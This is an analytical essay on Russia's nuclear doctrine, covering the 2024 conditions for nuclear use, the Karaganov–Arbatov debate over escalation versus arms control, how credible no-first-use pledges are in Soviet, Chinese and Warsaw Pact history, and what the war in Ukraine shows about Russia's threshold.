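In the official English translation, condition (c) covers "actions by an adversary affecting" critical sites, which is broader than the American translation's "a strike". Arbatov thinks Moscow probably means cyberattacks or electronic interference with its nuclear command, because other conditions on the list cover conventional attack and weapons of mass destruction.

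Condition (e) is the main addition and the hardest to interpret. Arbatov asks what counts as a massed launch, since Ukraine sometimes sends more than a hundred drones at a time. He also asks where the "reliable data" would come from, because Russia's early-warning satellites and radars detect ballistic missiles, not drones or cruise missiles. He thinks the condition shows what sort of conventional aggression Russia has in mind, an air attack on the infrastructure the state needs to survive. Dmitri Trenin, a foreign policy scholar at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, considers a massed attack sufficient whatever the weapons can do. If Trenin is right, Russia may already have had grounds for nuclear use and chosen not to act on them. Kozyulin also thinks recent events could have served as a pretext.

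The "and/or" in condition (d) means that a critical threat to Russian territory is enough, even if the government is safe. Russia counts the Ukrainian regions it annexed in 2022 as its own territory. Podvig (2026), in *The limits of nuclear threats*, doubts that the new wording strengthens the case for using nuclear weapons to hold them, since most of the world, including Russia's allies, does not recognise the annexation. Russia also does not define "critical". Losing a border village would presumably not qualify, but nobody outside the Kremlin can say how large a loss would.

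### How the wording on conventional attack changed

| Year | Document | When Russia might answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | First post-Soviet doctrine | Full text never published, but Russia dropped the Soviet no-first-use pledge |
| 2000 | Military doctrine | Large-scale aggression in situations critical to national security |
| 2010 | Military doctrine | A threat to the very existence of the state |
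| 2014 | Military doctrine | A threat to the very existence of the state |
| 2020 | Basic Principles | A threat to the very existence of the state |
| 2024 | Basic Principles | A critical threat to the sovereignty and/or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |

Sources disagree about when the "very existence" wording first appeared. TASS's *What is known about Russian nuclear deterrence policy*, a summary by the Russian state news agency, traces it to every military doctrine since 2000, and Arbatov traces something similar to 1993. PISM dates it to 2010, which fits the looser formula in the 2000 doctrine. The 2024 revision lowered Russia's declared threshold from its 2020 level, but only part of the way back to the position Russia had held for ten years after 2000.

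The 2014 military doctrine is still in force, so Russia now has two published thresholds for the same situation. They are not equivalent, because a state can lose a province and still exist. Krivolapov nevertheless reconciles them by treating the new wording as an explanation of the old.

Putin's remarks have sometimes gone beyond the written doctrine. In October 2018 he said that Russia's doctrine had no provision for a preventive strike, and that Russia would use nuclear weapons only once it was certain that an aggressor was attacking its territory. Arbatov observed in *Nuclear Deterrence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2019) that this amounted to a declaration of no first use, although the written doctrine still allowed first use against a conventional attack. In December 2022 Putin declined a request at a public meeting to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In June 2024 he said that Russia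 did not need a pre-emptive strike "yet".

Russia has published no newer version of the Basic Principles than the 2024 text. Pavel Podvig, an independent specialist on Russian nuclear forces, treated that text as the latest in November 2026, as did the Russian news site Pronedra on 2 December. According to *Rysk kärnvapendoktrin vid ett vägskäl* (Delaryd, 2026), however, the Swedish Defence Research Agency has concluded that Russia may need to rethink its nuclear strategy as its security situation changes.

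### Russia's policy against the six components

| Component of a strictly defensive strategy | Russian policy | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Sole purpose | Uses nuclear weapons to deter conventional aggression too | No |
| No first use | Reserves the right to first use | No |
| Survivable forces that cannot disarm the other side | Has submarines and mobile missiles, but also heavy silo missiles with many warheads | Partly |
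| No launch on warning | Lists a warning of missile launches as grounds for nuclear use | No |
| No battlefield or forward-based weapons | Keeps about 1,794 nonstrategic warheads and says it has placed some in Belarus | No |
| Restraint in missile defence and conventional counterforce | Lists other states' weapons of this kind as dangers, but sets no limits on its own | No |

Russia does best on the third component because neither superpower could disarm the other. Arbatov reported in 2019 that, in realistic simulations, an attacker could destroy at most half of the other side's strategic forces and would use 20 percent more weapons than it destroyed. He also estimated that the share of the two arsenals with a good chance of surviving an attack had risen from 30–40 percent around 1990 to 60–70 percent.

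This advantage may shrink. *Russia's Nuclear Deterrent and Its Weapons Procurement*, Sidharth Kaushal's October 2026 study for the London defence institute RUSI, forecasts a shift towards an "offence-dominated posture" with options to strike early.

The United States would not do much better on this test. It also keeps the option of first use, stations nuclear bombs in Europe and refuses to limit its missile defences. Russia's low score therefore shows that Moscow means something different by "defensive" than advocates of a strictly defensive strategy do, but not that Russia is unusually aggressive.

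### Why Moscow calls first use defensive

Russia officially argues that it would use nuclear weapons only in response to an adversary's actions. All five conditions in paragraph 19 begin with an attack or the warning of one, and paragraph 5 calls nuclear use "an extreme and compelled measure". By this argument, using nuclear weapons first can still be defensive, just as a man who shoots an attacker armed with a knife is defending himself.

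Western governments have accepted similar language. In January 2022 Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France jointly declared that nuclear weapons should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war". Of the five, only China had pledged not to use nuclear weapons first.

International law gives the argument some support, though less since 2024. According to Pronedra, the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict. The court did not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Russia's old condition for nuclear use, a threat to the very existence of the state, was close to that undecided case. The 2024 wording, which includes a critical threat to territorial integrity, is broader because a country can survive the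 loss of territory.

A larger problem is that the argument depends on who counts as the aggressor. Putin has justified the invasion of Ukraine by claiming that Kyiv was about to attack in the Donbas. A government that regards its own invasion as defence may regard the victim's counterattack as aggression. In *Nuclear Metamorphoses*, Arbatov noted that Putin described NATO's expansion as a threat to the very existence of the Russian state in his speech announcing the invasion. Moscow could therefore apply even the stricter formula to political changes it dislikes. Podvig found such claims unconvincing, because Russia could avoid defeat by ending the war and withdrawing.

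When Putin declined in 2022 to promise no first use, he said that if Russia would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, it would not be the second either, because its ability to use them after a nuclear strike on its territory would be very limited. Arbatov tested this with a rough calculation. He assumed that all of Russia's strategic forces were on full alert and that an American first strike destroyed 90 percent of Russia's silo missiles. Russia would lose about 40 percent of the warheads it could have fired on warning, but it would still have 700 to 800, while the United States has only ten cities with more than a million people and about 270 with more than 100,000.

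By this calculation, Russia could wait for an attack to land and still inflict unacceptable damage. Arbatov pointed out that Russia could also have pledged no first use while keeping launch on warning. He suspected that Putin had two further reasons to refuse. The first was that in a large conventional war, attacks on Russia's radars and command posts could turn a planned launch on warning into a Russian first strike. The second was that Moscow wants nuclear weapons to deter conventional attack, which a no-first-use pledge would rule out. This last reason is probably the most important, because better-protected missiles would not remove it.

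### Does the 2024 text make war less likely?

Several Russian analysts believe the revision strengthened stability. Krivolapov argues that by listing its conditions for nuclear use in detail, Moscow tells adversaries that it will not use nuclear weapons in other circumstances, so they are less likely to act rashly in the mistaken belief that a Russian strike is coming. This is a sensible answer to Schelling's problem of mutual fear. Topychkanov praises Moscow for announcing the changes in advance and publishing them instead of leaving its rivals to speculate.

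These benefits depend on clear conditions, and Russia has kept the important ones vague. Prokhor Tebin, a military analyst at the Higher School of Economics, praises the document for clarifying many issues while retaining "a significant degree of ambiguity". But if an adversary doesn't know what "massive" means, it can't tell whether a large conventional air raid would bring a nuclear reply. That uncertainty might prevent the raid, but if war had already begun, it would also give NATO a reason to destroy Russian nuclear launchers early. Arbatov warns that if the United States keeps bombers with long-range cruise missiles on permanent patrol, Russia could mistake a flight for condition (e).

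Others mean something different by stability. Trenin hopes the new text will scare Western governments into doing less for Ukraine, and so prevent a direct war between Russia and NATO. Kozyulin says the revision leaves no free rungs on the "escalation ladder", meaning that all sides must now be extremely careful. Having fewer steps before nuclear use may encourage caution, but it also leaves less room to correct a mistake.

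When Putin announced the main changes in September 2024, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, called them "totally irresponsible". NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said much the same but advised against overreacting. After Russia published the revised doctrine, Kimball (2024) judged in *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* that Russia appeared to have lowered its threshold for nuclear use.

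Many of the Russian analysts agree. Kozyulin finds the threshold "noticeably" lower, Tebin says Moscow lowered it in a restrained and responsible way, and Arbatov concedes that one could read the new formula as lowering it somewhat. The main disagreement is about how much a declared threshold matters.

PISM thinks the revision of the doctrine matters little for the chance of nuclear use in Ukraine, because the decision would depend on Putin's calculations and a nuclear attack would remain very risky for Russia. The institute sees the revision mainly as an attempt to frighten Western governments, and as a sign that Russia's conventional forces have weakened. Russia published it less than two days after media reported that the United States had let Ukraine fire longer-range American missiles into Russia.

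Podvig gives the doctrine's wording more weight. He recalls that in 2022, under international pressure, Russian officials denied planning nuclear use in Ukraine and pointed to the strict conditions in their doctrine. Other governments could then judge Russian threats against those conditions. If he is right, the revision does harm even if it does not make Putin more willing to use nuclear weapons, because the conditions critics can hold him to are now looser.

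### Karaganov's case for restoring fear

Some influential Russians wanted Moscow to go much further. The best known, Sergei Karaganov, an academic at the Higher School of Economics, has called publicly since 2023 for Russia to threaten, and if necessary carry out, nuclear strikes on European countries that help Ukraine. *From Restraining to Deterring* (Trenin, Avakyants and Karaganov, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. It is the public edition of a report that the three men presented to the Russian leadership.

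They see a failure in Ukraine, where Russia's nuclear weapons kept NATO troops out but did not stop NATO from arming the country and hoping for a Russian defeat. They blame the high threshold for nuclear use in the 2020 text, which let Western leaders assume that Russia would never act. They want to replace the usual Russian word for deterrence, *sderzhivanie* ("restraining"), with *ustrashenie* ("instilling fear"). They also think fear of nuclear war has faded everywhere, and that restoring it would help prevent a world war in the coming decades.

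To restore it, they propose that Russia escalate through a long series of steps, going only as far as necessary. The early steps include warnings, exercises that rehearse nuclear strikes on named NATO countries, and underground nuclear tests. Later ones include disabling Western satellites and firing conventional missiles at supply hubs in Europe. As a last warning, Russia would test a warhead of more than 50 megatons, over 3,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Nuclear strikes on NATO countries would be an "absolute last resort". If attacks on Russia continued, it would launch a second round and then a third, which would hit American bases in Europe and beyond.

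Moscow would stay in contact with Washington throughout and offer it a way out of the conflict without humiliation. The plan depends on the United States accepting this offer, and Trenin and colleagues expect the Americans to retreat rather than risk strikes on their own territory.

The Kremlin accepted part of this programme in November 2024. Its proponents had wanted to replace a threat to "the very existence of the state" as grounds for nuclear use with a threat to Russia's "strategically important national interests", which could have meant almost anything. The Kremlin chose a narrower condition, a threat to sovereignty or territory. It adopted something close to their proposals on massed conventional attacks and on non-nuclear states fighting with a nuclear power's support. They had also wanted attacks on nuclear and hydroelectric plants to be grounds for nuclear use, but the Kremlin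 listed attacks on hazardous facilities only as a danger.

Moscow left out the most radical ideas of Trenin and colleagues, including an explicit right to demonstration explosions and pre-emptive nuclear strikes. They also wanted military commanders to make specific decisions on nuclear use once the president had approved it in principle, but the published text keeps command centralised. Its title still uses the word *sderzhivanie* for deterrence.

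Karaganov and his co-authors recognise a serious problem with their plan. They write that if a limited nuclear strike did not lead to a global catastrophe, nuclear weapons would become less useful for preventing war. The plan is meant to restore fear of nuclear weapons, but the better it worked, the less everyone would fear them afterwards. Other states might also conclude that a few nuclear strikes are an effective way to win a war.

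### Arbatov's case for arms control

Arbatov, who heads the Center for International Security at IMEMO, a research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, considers such proposals a path to "national suicide". His main objection is that arguments like Karaganov's describe Russia's strike and the West's retreat, but not what happens if the West strikes back. American officials had said that nuclear use in Ukraine would bring a massive conventional attack on Russia's forces and military industry, and had hinted at something worse if Russia hit a NATO country. Arbatov expects each side to retaliate until they reach a full nuclear exchange. He cites an estimate of 90 million casualties in Russia and NATO from the explosions alone.

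Nobody can prove that escalation would go so far, but Karaganov's argument holds only if it is nearly certain that it would not. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that the West would back down, a 10 percent chance of 90 million casualties would mean 9 million expected casualties, a large share of them Russian.

Arbatov also points out a tension in the theory of limited nuclear war. Its advocates assume that a small strike would stay small because both sides know that an all-out exchange would destroy them. This applies the stability-instability paradox to nuclear weapons themselves. Karaganov's plan needs Russia to be confident enough in this assumption to fire, but it works only if Washington believes that a small strike might well lead to an all-out exchange and is frightened enough to give in.

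Arbatov himself argues that deterrence is never purely peaceful. To decide how many weapons it needs to deter an enemy, a state has to choose targets, estimate losses and plan how to fight. The same missiles and plans serve both to prevent a nuclear war and to wage one. In his view, treaties keep these purposes apart by limiting the weapons best suited to a first strike and letting each side inspect the other. Without treaties, deterrence feeds an arms race, and any serious crisis between the great powers could bring them close to nuclear war.

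Arbatov accuses Karaganov of helping to dismantle those treaties. In 2017 Karaganov called numerical parity a "meaningless principle" and proposed replacing arms reductions with a broad dialogue among all the nuclear powers. By 2023, Arbatov wrote, the treaties were collapsing and the dialogue had not begun.

Arbatov goes too far when he suggests that nuclear weapons primarily serve deterrence if a treaty limits them and war if it doesn't. New START's expiry in February 2026 did not in itself change the purpose of Russia's submarine missiles. China's small Cold War arsenal was under no treaty limits, yet it was much better suited to retaliation than to a first strike. Arbatov's narrower claim is stronger: inspections and data exchanges made it harder for the United States and Russia to mistake each other's intentions. The two countries carried out more than 330 inspections under New START.

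Arbatov does not advocate a strictly defensive strategy either. He blames the United States for starting the collapse of arms control by leaving the treaty on missile defence in 2002. In his essay on the 2024 text, he urges Moscow to reject a nuclear first strike, limited nuclear war and "controlled nuclear escalation", but he does not ask it to pledge no first use. He would put more submarines on patrol, combine silo and mobile missiles, and protect the command system better. Russia could take these measures, which belong to the third component, without American agreement. The treaties do require that agreement, and he expects Washington to insist on including China.

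### Statements in 2025 and 2026

Putin has kept some distance from Karaganov. In an interview released on 4 May 2025, he said that Russia had not needed nuclear weapons in Ukraine and that he hoped it would not, according to Pronedra. On 1 October 2026 he told the Valdai Forum, an annual meeting of Russia experts, that ever harsher retaliation leads to "a fatal point of no return". The Moscow Times' *Putin Says World Is Living Through Dangerous Moment and Warns of Risk* (2026) reports that he also called it essential that nobody ever use weapons of mass destruction.

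Karaganov has become more explicit. In January 2026 he named three European targets for Russian nuclear weapons in an interview with the American commentator Tucker Carlson, according to Euronews' *Deutschland zuerst* (2026). On 25 September he told the Russian state news outlet Vesti that Russia must be ready for nuclear strikes on Europe and could easily win a nuclear war there, although he called using nuclear weapons a "great sin". Life.ru reported that on the day of Putin's Valdai speech he said it was "never too late" for a preventive nuclear strike, but that he would like to avoid one. The same day, the newspaper Vedomosti quoted him praising statements that Russia was ready to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacked Kaliningrad. He thought the statements would sober up "mad Europeans".

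His claim that Russia could win contradicts the official line. Eight weeks later in Shenzhen, Putin joined Trump and Xi in affirming that nobody can win a nuclear war. But the Kremlin's message is mixed. The state outlet Sputnik reported the declaration under the headline *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026). Putin also told the West at Valdai that escalation may end in catastrophe and blamed the danger on others' "arrogance and overconfidence", which can serve as both a call for restraint and a threat.

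The Polish general Jarosław Gromadziński dismissed Karaganov's list of targets as "propaganda and intimidation". That is plausible, since a professor can frighten European voters without committing the Russian government to anything. But the Kremlin did adopt some of what Karaganov and his co-authors proposed in 2024, so his ideas are not only propaganda.

On 2 October 2026 Karaganov told Vesti he was glad that Russian leaders had begun to speak seriously about using nuclear weapons, and urged them to back their words by moving weapons and holding exercises. In their 2024 book, he, Trenin and Avakyants write that if Russia is about to strike, it should signal this by taking warheads out of their depots and delivering them to combat units, where foreign reconnaissance can see them.

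## Whether defensive pledges are believed and kept

Words alone are easy to doubt, whether a government wants to reassure a rival or frighten it. A promise never to use nuclear weapons first requires almost no effort to make, and a leader could break it in the few minutes it takes to order a launch.

Sceptics therefore dismiss such promises as "cheap talk". Tannenwald (2019), in *It's Time for a U.S. No-First-Use Nuclear Policy*, replies that a pledge means something once a state builds it into its forces and plans. She cites Robert McNamara, who soon after becoming secretary of defense in 1961 ordered the American military chiefs to work out how many strategic weapons they needed on the assumption that "we will not strike first with such weapons". He was partly trying to resist Air Force demands for the huge arsenal a first strike would require.

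His order did not remove pre-emption from American war plans. Those plans consistently included an option to attack first on warning that the other side was about to strike, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). McNamara's assumption may have limited what the United States bought without limiting its readiness to strike first.

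The National Institute for Public Policy (2016) makes a different objection. Two advocates of no first use, Daryl Kimball and Kingston Reif, had argued that an American pledge would calm Russia and China, but conceded that neither could be sure of it. The institute thinks this concession destroys the main benefit they claimed. But a pledge can reassure a rival that still has doubts, as long as it lowers the rival's estimate of the chance of being attacked. In the version of Schelling's game where a player should attack if it sees more than a 10 percent chance of being attacked, a pledge that lowers its estimate from 15 percent to 8 is enough to prevent a war.

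### How much a promise should change a rival's mind

Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be defensive or aggressive. If 80% of states of each type would pledge no first use, hearing the pledge leaves the odds even. An aggressive state has good reason to make the pledge, since it gives up nothing and may make its victim less wary.

Suppose that 60 of the defensive states would take their forces off alert, but only 10 of the aggressive ones would. A government that sees its rival do this should put the chance that the rival is defensive at 60 in 70, or about 86 percent. Taking forces off alert is informative because an aggressive state loses more by doing it, since it gives up the chance of a surprise attack.

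| What the rival does | Defensive states that would do it | Aggressive states that would do it | Chance it is defensive, starting from 50% | Chance it is defensive, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges no first use | 80% | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Takes its forces off alert | 60% | 10% | 86% | 40% |
| Leaves its forces on alert | 40% | 90% | 31% | 5% |

These numbers are invented, but the last column illustrates why the governments that most need reassurance are the hardest to reassure. A government that starts out deeply suspicious still thinks its rival is probably aggressive after seeing the rival stand down its forces. It would need another independent sign of the same strength to reach 80 percent.

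*When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) examines how rivals reacted to Soviet, Chinese and Indian pledges not to use nuclear weapons first. It concludes that a rival believes such a pledge only when relations are already fairly good, or when the state making it is unable to use nuclear weapons first against that rival. Three countries are a small sample, but if the pattern holds, a pledge is least likely to reassure enemies in a crisis, when its advocates most want it to work.

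Allies may react more strongly than adversaries to an American defensive pledge. Panda and Narang point out that adversaries care more about what American nuclear weapons can do, while allies listen closely to what the United States says about them. A pledge with no change in forces could therefore worry Japan and Poland without reassuring Russia.

### The Soviet pledge and the East German files

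Leonid Brezhnev pledged in a formal message to the United Nations in June 1982 that the Soviet Union would not use nuclear weapons first, according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. NATO leaders doubted that the promise had any substance.

NATO had reason to doubt the Soviet Union's 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. According to the CIA's secret assessment *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986), the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies believed they had the stronger conventional forces in Europe and could win a war there without using nuclear weapons first. A Soviet government would therefore have wanted a war to stay conventional whether it planned to conquer Western Europe or only feared a NATO attack. Since it could have made the pledge in either case, NATO learned little from it about Soviet intentions.

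After German reunification in 1990, the West German defence ministry took over the East German army's files. *Warsaw Pact Military Doctrines in the 70s and 80s* (Heuser, 1993) uses them to show that Pact exercises had always assumed an offensive that would reach the Channel in a few days. Defensive strategies appeared only gradually under Gorbachev, and East Germany opposed them. *By Blood, Not Ballots* (Boll, 1994) adds that planners had already chosen nuclear targets deep behind NATO's front, and that 78 to 90 tactical nuclear weapons were available to support East German troops.

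These plans are hard to reconcile with the idea of a defensive alliance, but they don't in themselves contradict the pledge, which did not rule out a conventional invasion. Boll infers from Pact war games that commanders would have been allowed to use nuclear weapons from the start of an offensive, but acknowledges that nobody had found a document explaining how Soviet leaders would have made that decision. A simulated nuclear strike proves little unless we know which side fired first, and the CIA noted that Pact exercises increasingly had NATO do so, partly for propaganda.

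The dates of the exercises are more useful for judging whether the pledge changed how the Pact trained. If it had, simulated nuclear strikes should have become rarer soon after 1982 and stayed rare. In 1983 the Pact's commander, Marshal Viktor Kulikov, was still saying that war would force the Pact "to use our entire arsenal". Nuclear operations seem to have dropped out of exercises in the mid-1980s, but they returned in 1988. In 1989 Pact staffs practised devastating the West German region of Schleswig-Holstein with 76 nuclear weapons. Soviet and East German forces simulated a nuclear attack on NATO troops as late as June 1990, after the Berlin Wall had fallen.

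### Pre-emption as an unwritten exception

Much of the disagreement about Soviet intentions concerns pre-emption, meaning firing because the enemy seems about to fire. Pre-emption is still first use, but a general who expects enemy missiles within the hour may see it as self-defence.

The CIA judged in 1986 that Soviet leaders would approve first use only to pre-empt a large NATO strike or to avoid general defeat. Warsaw Pact theorists thought defeat so unlikely that they gave serious attention only to pre-emption. They were almost certain that NATO would use nuclear weapons once Pact armies tried to cross the Rhine. A successful invasion would therefore have brought the war closer to the point at which Soviet doctrine called for a massive nuclear strike. The CIA also thought the Soviet military lacked confidence in its ability to detect NATO's preparations. If the Soviet no-first-use pledge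 had an unwritten exception for pre-emption, it would have been least reliable at the most dangerous point of the war.

The National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) describes other documents confirming that the Pact had plans before 1982 to use nuclear weapons first, ostensibly to pre-empt NATO. The main ones date from 1977 and 1978, so they aren't evidence of whether Moscow kept its later promise.

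Former Soviet officers gave a more favourable account to BDM, a Pentagon contractor that interviewed them around the time the Soviet Union collapsed. According to Burr and Savranskaya's summary of BDM's 1995 study, the interviewees said that no first use had been real policy since the mid-1970s and that Brezhnev had renounced pre-emption in 1980. If that is true, the 1982 pledge made an existing policy public and changed no plans.

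The officers' dates are hard to reconcile with the papers from 1977 and 1978, and with what the CIA believed in 1986. The officers also had reasons to present themselves as peaceful, and Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded by it. But the CIA was interpreting military writings and exercises from outside, and the BDM analysts concluded that American experts had generally overestimated Soviet aggressiveness.

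Some of what the officers described suggests real caution. A 1968 Soviet defence ministry study found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. If NATO troops were about to overrun a nuclear weapons site, the standard procedure was to destroy the weapons rather than fire them. Most likely, Soviet leaders sincerely wanted to avoid using nuclear weapons first, but their military kept plans that could have led them to do so anyway.

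### The defensive doctrine of 1987

Gorbachev tried to bring the plans into line with the promises. In May 1987 the Warsaw Pact declared its doctrine "strictly defensive". Fritz Streletz told the East German leader that the Pact would never start military action unless attacked and would never use nuclear weapons first (Streletz 1987, *Letter, Fritz Streletz to Comrade Erich Honecker*). That November the defence minister, Heinz Kessler, stressed the need to defend the Pact's territory at the border between the two Germanys (Kessler 1987, *Letter, Heinz Kessler to Comrade Erich Honecker*). This suggests that commanders were at least considering how to fight a defensive war.

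But nuclear exercises resumed the next year. Stoecker (1988) had suggested in *Eastern Europe's northern tier and proposed changes in Warsaw Pact military doctrine* that Polish, Czechoslovak and East German officers might lack enthusiasm for the new doctrine because they worried about defending their own countries. Boll doubts that the declarations were simply meant to deceive. According to the National Security Archive, offensive strategy was so deeply rooted in the Soviet system that Gorbachev could not replace it before the system collapsed.

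In the meantime, a Western observer could hardly have told a slow but sincere reform from a deception. The withdrawal of tank divisions that Gorbachev announced in December 1988 was a much clearer signal.

### Why NATO's own plans did not reassure Moscow

The Soviet side was no better at recognising defensive intentions. Warsaw Pact spies had extensive access to secret NATO planning documents that the National Security Archive calls unequivocally defensive. Pact analysts still misread them, largely because Marxist-Leninist doctrine held that capitalist states were irreconcilably hostile. The CIA also found that Pact writers wrongly assumed NATO's command system and military doctrine were like their own, and so expected NATO to launch the kind of massed nuclear strike they would have launched themselves.

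Nearly all the officers BDM interviewed said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike. Their evidence included satellite photographs of American missile silos that were close together and poorly protected. The Soviet high command concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for firing first. This inference was sensible by Schelling's logic, but mistaken if the Americans had built their silos that way for other reasons.

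A published pledge had little chance of convincing Moscow if stolen war plans could not. Better-protected silos, however, would have removed one of the Soviet officers' reasons for suspicion, whatever their views on capitalism.

### Russia's promise to China

A year after dropping its general pledge, Russia made a narrower one with China. On 3 September 1994, the two countries promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other or aim strategic ones at each other. Boris Yeltsin and Jiang Zemin restated both commitments in the *Joint Declaration by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (1996). The two countries later put them in a friendship treaty, which they extended for five years in 2021, according to Fink (2021).

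Nobody outside the two governments can check the promise about targets, and a crew can reload a missile's target data within minutes. Russia made a similar arrangement with the United States the same year. In a joint statement published by the American Presidency Project, Yeltsin and Bill Clinton said they would detarget their strategic missiles by 30 May 1994. Detargeting may slightly reduce the harm from an accidental launch, but it does little to prevent a deliberate one.

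Relations between Moscow and Beijing had improved before the two governments made their pledge. They had settled most of their border by treaty, and by 1996 they were negotiating troop cuts in the border areas, where any remaining forces were to be purely defensive. The case fits the conclusion of Talmadge and colleagues that pledges are believable when relations are already good, but it can't show that the pledge improved relations. No crisis has tested the pledge, and the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's 2024 doctrine make no exception for China.

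Even partners may doubt each other's defensive pledges. In *The Nuclear Dimension in Russia-China Strategic Partnership*, Baev (2026) thinks Moscow sees China's proposals for a wider no-first-use agreement as self-serving cover for the growth of the Chinese arsenal. Russia avoids contradicting the proposals openly because it needs Beijing's support. Baev also thinks Xi's objections to nuclear threats probably helped persuade Putin to choose more careful wording in 2024. If so, China's position influenced Russian policy without Russia having to believe it was sincere.

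### "A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought"

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in Geneva in November 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin repeated the sentence in June 2021, and the leaders of all five recognised nuclear powers did so in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks later.

The invasion did not break the commitment, because Russia used conventional weapons. The sentence also leaves room for nuclear threats, since a government can believe that nobody would win a nuclear war and still threaten to start one, hoping that the other side will back down. Mikhail Troitskiy, a Russian political scientist, made this criticism of the 2021 version in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network. Biden and Putin had not ruled out finding themselves with "no other choice" but to use nuclear weapons,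 and they promised no concrete action beyond further talks. In 1990, by contrast, Bush and Gorbachev had committed themselves to reducing the incentives for a first strike, which gave their negotiators a specific goal.

The Shenzhen declaration of 19 November 2026 is closer to the 2021 statement. In Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the nuclear passage is the last of four points and has only two sentences. Trump, Xi and Putin repeat the 1985 formula, then promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Open Magazine's *'A nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026) notes that they did not set a timetable for negotiations or a target for cuts. Trump had spoken at the summit of reducing the number of nuclear weapons, but the joint text does not mention reductions.

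Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Kimball called the nuclear sentence "positive" but said that action had to follow. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, more harshly treats it as a repeat of an earlier vow.

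Croucher is nearly right about the sentence's value as a signal. Suppose 99 percent of defensive states and 95 percent of aggressive ones would sign such a sentence. Signing would then raise the chance that a state is defensive from 50 percent to only 51, while refusing would lower it to about 17. So we learn very little when leaders repeat the sentence, but we would have reason to worry if one stopped. Other governments can also quote it back at a leader who threatens nuclear war, which may lose him some support abroad.

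### What would show that a pledge had changed war plans

The best evidence would be documents from before and after a pledge showing that commanders lost the authority, targets and procedures for using nuclear weapons first. Such documents usually stay secret for decades, so outsiders have to rely in the meantime on weaker signs, each of which can mislead.

| Sign | Why it would count | How it could mislead |
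|---|---|---|
| In exercises, a side that is losing a conventional war does not turn to nuclear weapons | The military is practising the situation in which keeping the pledge is hardest | The state may stage the exercise for foreign observers |
| Inspectors confirm that warheads are stored away from missiles | First use would take longer and be easier to notice | The state may have hidden warheads elsewhere |
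| The state retires weapons suited mainly to first use | It loses real military options | The weapons may have been obsolete |
| The state builds conventional forces to replace its nuclear threats | It pays for an alternative to first use | It may want those forces for an attack |
| The pledge survives after the conventional balance turns against the state | Keeping it has become costly | The state may have kept secret plans to break it |

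Gorbachev gave up many nuclear weapons, but he did so at least five years after Brezhnev's pledge and for his own reasons, so the pledge deserves little of the credit. The Pact exercises usually showed the Pact winning, so they are weak evidence of whether the Soviet Union would have kept the pledge while losing. The CIA knew of no major exercise in which Pact forces advanced beyond the Rhine without either side using nuclear weapons.

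The Soviet pledge failed the last test in the table. Russia gave it up in 1993, after 11 years, once its conventional forces had declined. Tannenwald adds that the United States had never reciprocated. The withdrawal doesn't prove that Moscow had taken the pledge seriously. Even a government that meant to ignore the pledge would have had a practical reason to withdraw it publicly, because a threat of first use can't deter a conventional attack unless the attacker knows about it.

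## What the war in Ukraine shows about Russia's nuclear threshold

A state's nuclear threshold is the point in a conflict at which it would use nuclear weapons, which may be well above or below the point it announces. Before 2022, outsiders had to estimate Russia's threshold from military journals, exercises and published doctrine. Since then, Russia has abandoned a city it had just annexed, lost control of some of its own territory for about eight months and had strategic bombers burn on their runways, all without using a nuclear weapon.

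### The dispute over "escalate to de-escalate"

During the 2010s, many American officials came to believe that Russia planned to "escalate to de-escalate". They thought it would fire a few nuclear weapons early in a conventional war, counting on the shock to end the war on Russian terms. They worried most about the Baltic states, where Russia might seize territory quickly and then use nuclear weapons to stop NATO from taking it back. The US nuclear review of 2018 used this danger to justify the 8-kiloton warhead that some American submarines now carry.

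The best evidence for the claim is more than 20 years old. In *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, Minic (2025) uses Russian military journals to trace how, between 1993 and 2003, officers developed a theory of limited nuclear first use against a conventional attack. They wanted a strike to cause more terror than destruction, and they expected Western societies to be especially sensitive to losses. Most preferred to strike near the start of a war, partly because they doubted that short-range nuclear weapons would survive precision conventional strikes for long. One article from 2000 suggested targeting Western Europe's nuclear power plants from the outset. In 2003 an official document described "de-escalation" as forcing an enemy to stop fighting by threatening or carrying out strikes of varying scope.

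But Russian theorists do not use the phrase "escalate to de-escalate", and "de-escalation" appears in no other doctrinal document. In exercises between 2004 and 2010, Russian forces crossed the nuclear threshold only in the last phase of a conventional war, once the enemy had proved overwhelmingly superior. Minic thinks Russia has probably never had a clear and stable concept of limited nuclear strikes, though he still counts them as part of its strategy. This evidence supports the idea that Russia might use a few nuclear weapons to stop a war it was losing badly much more than the idea that it would use them early to protect a conquest.

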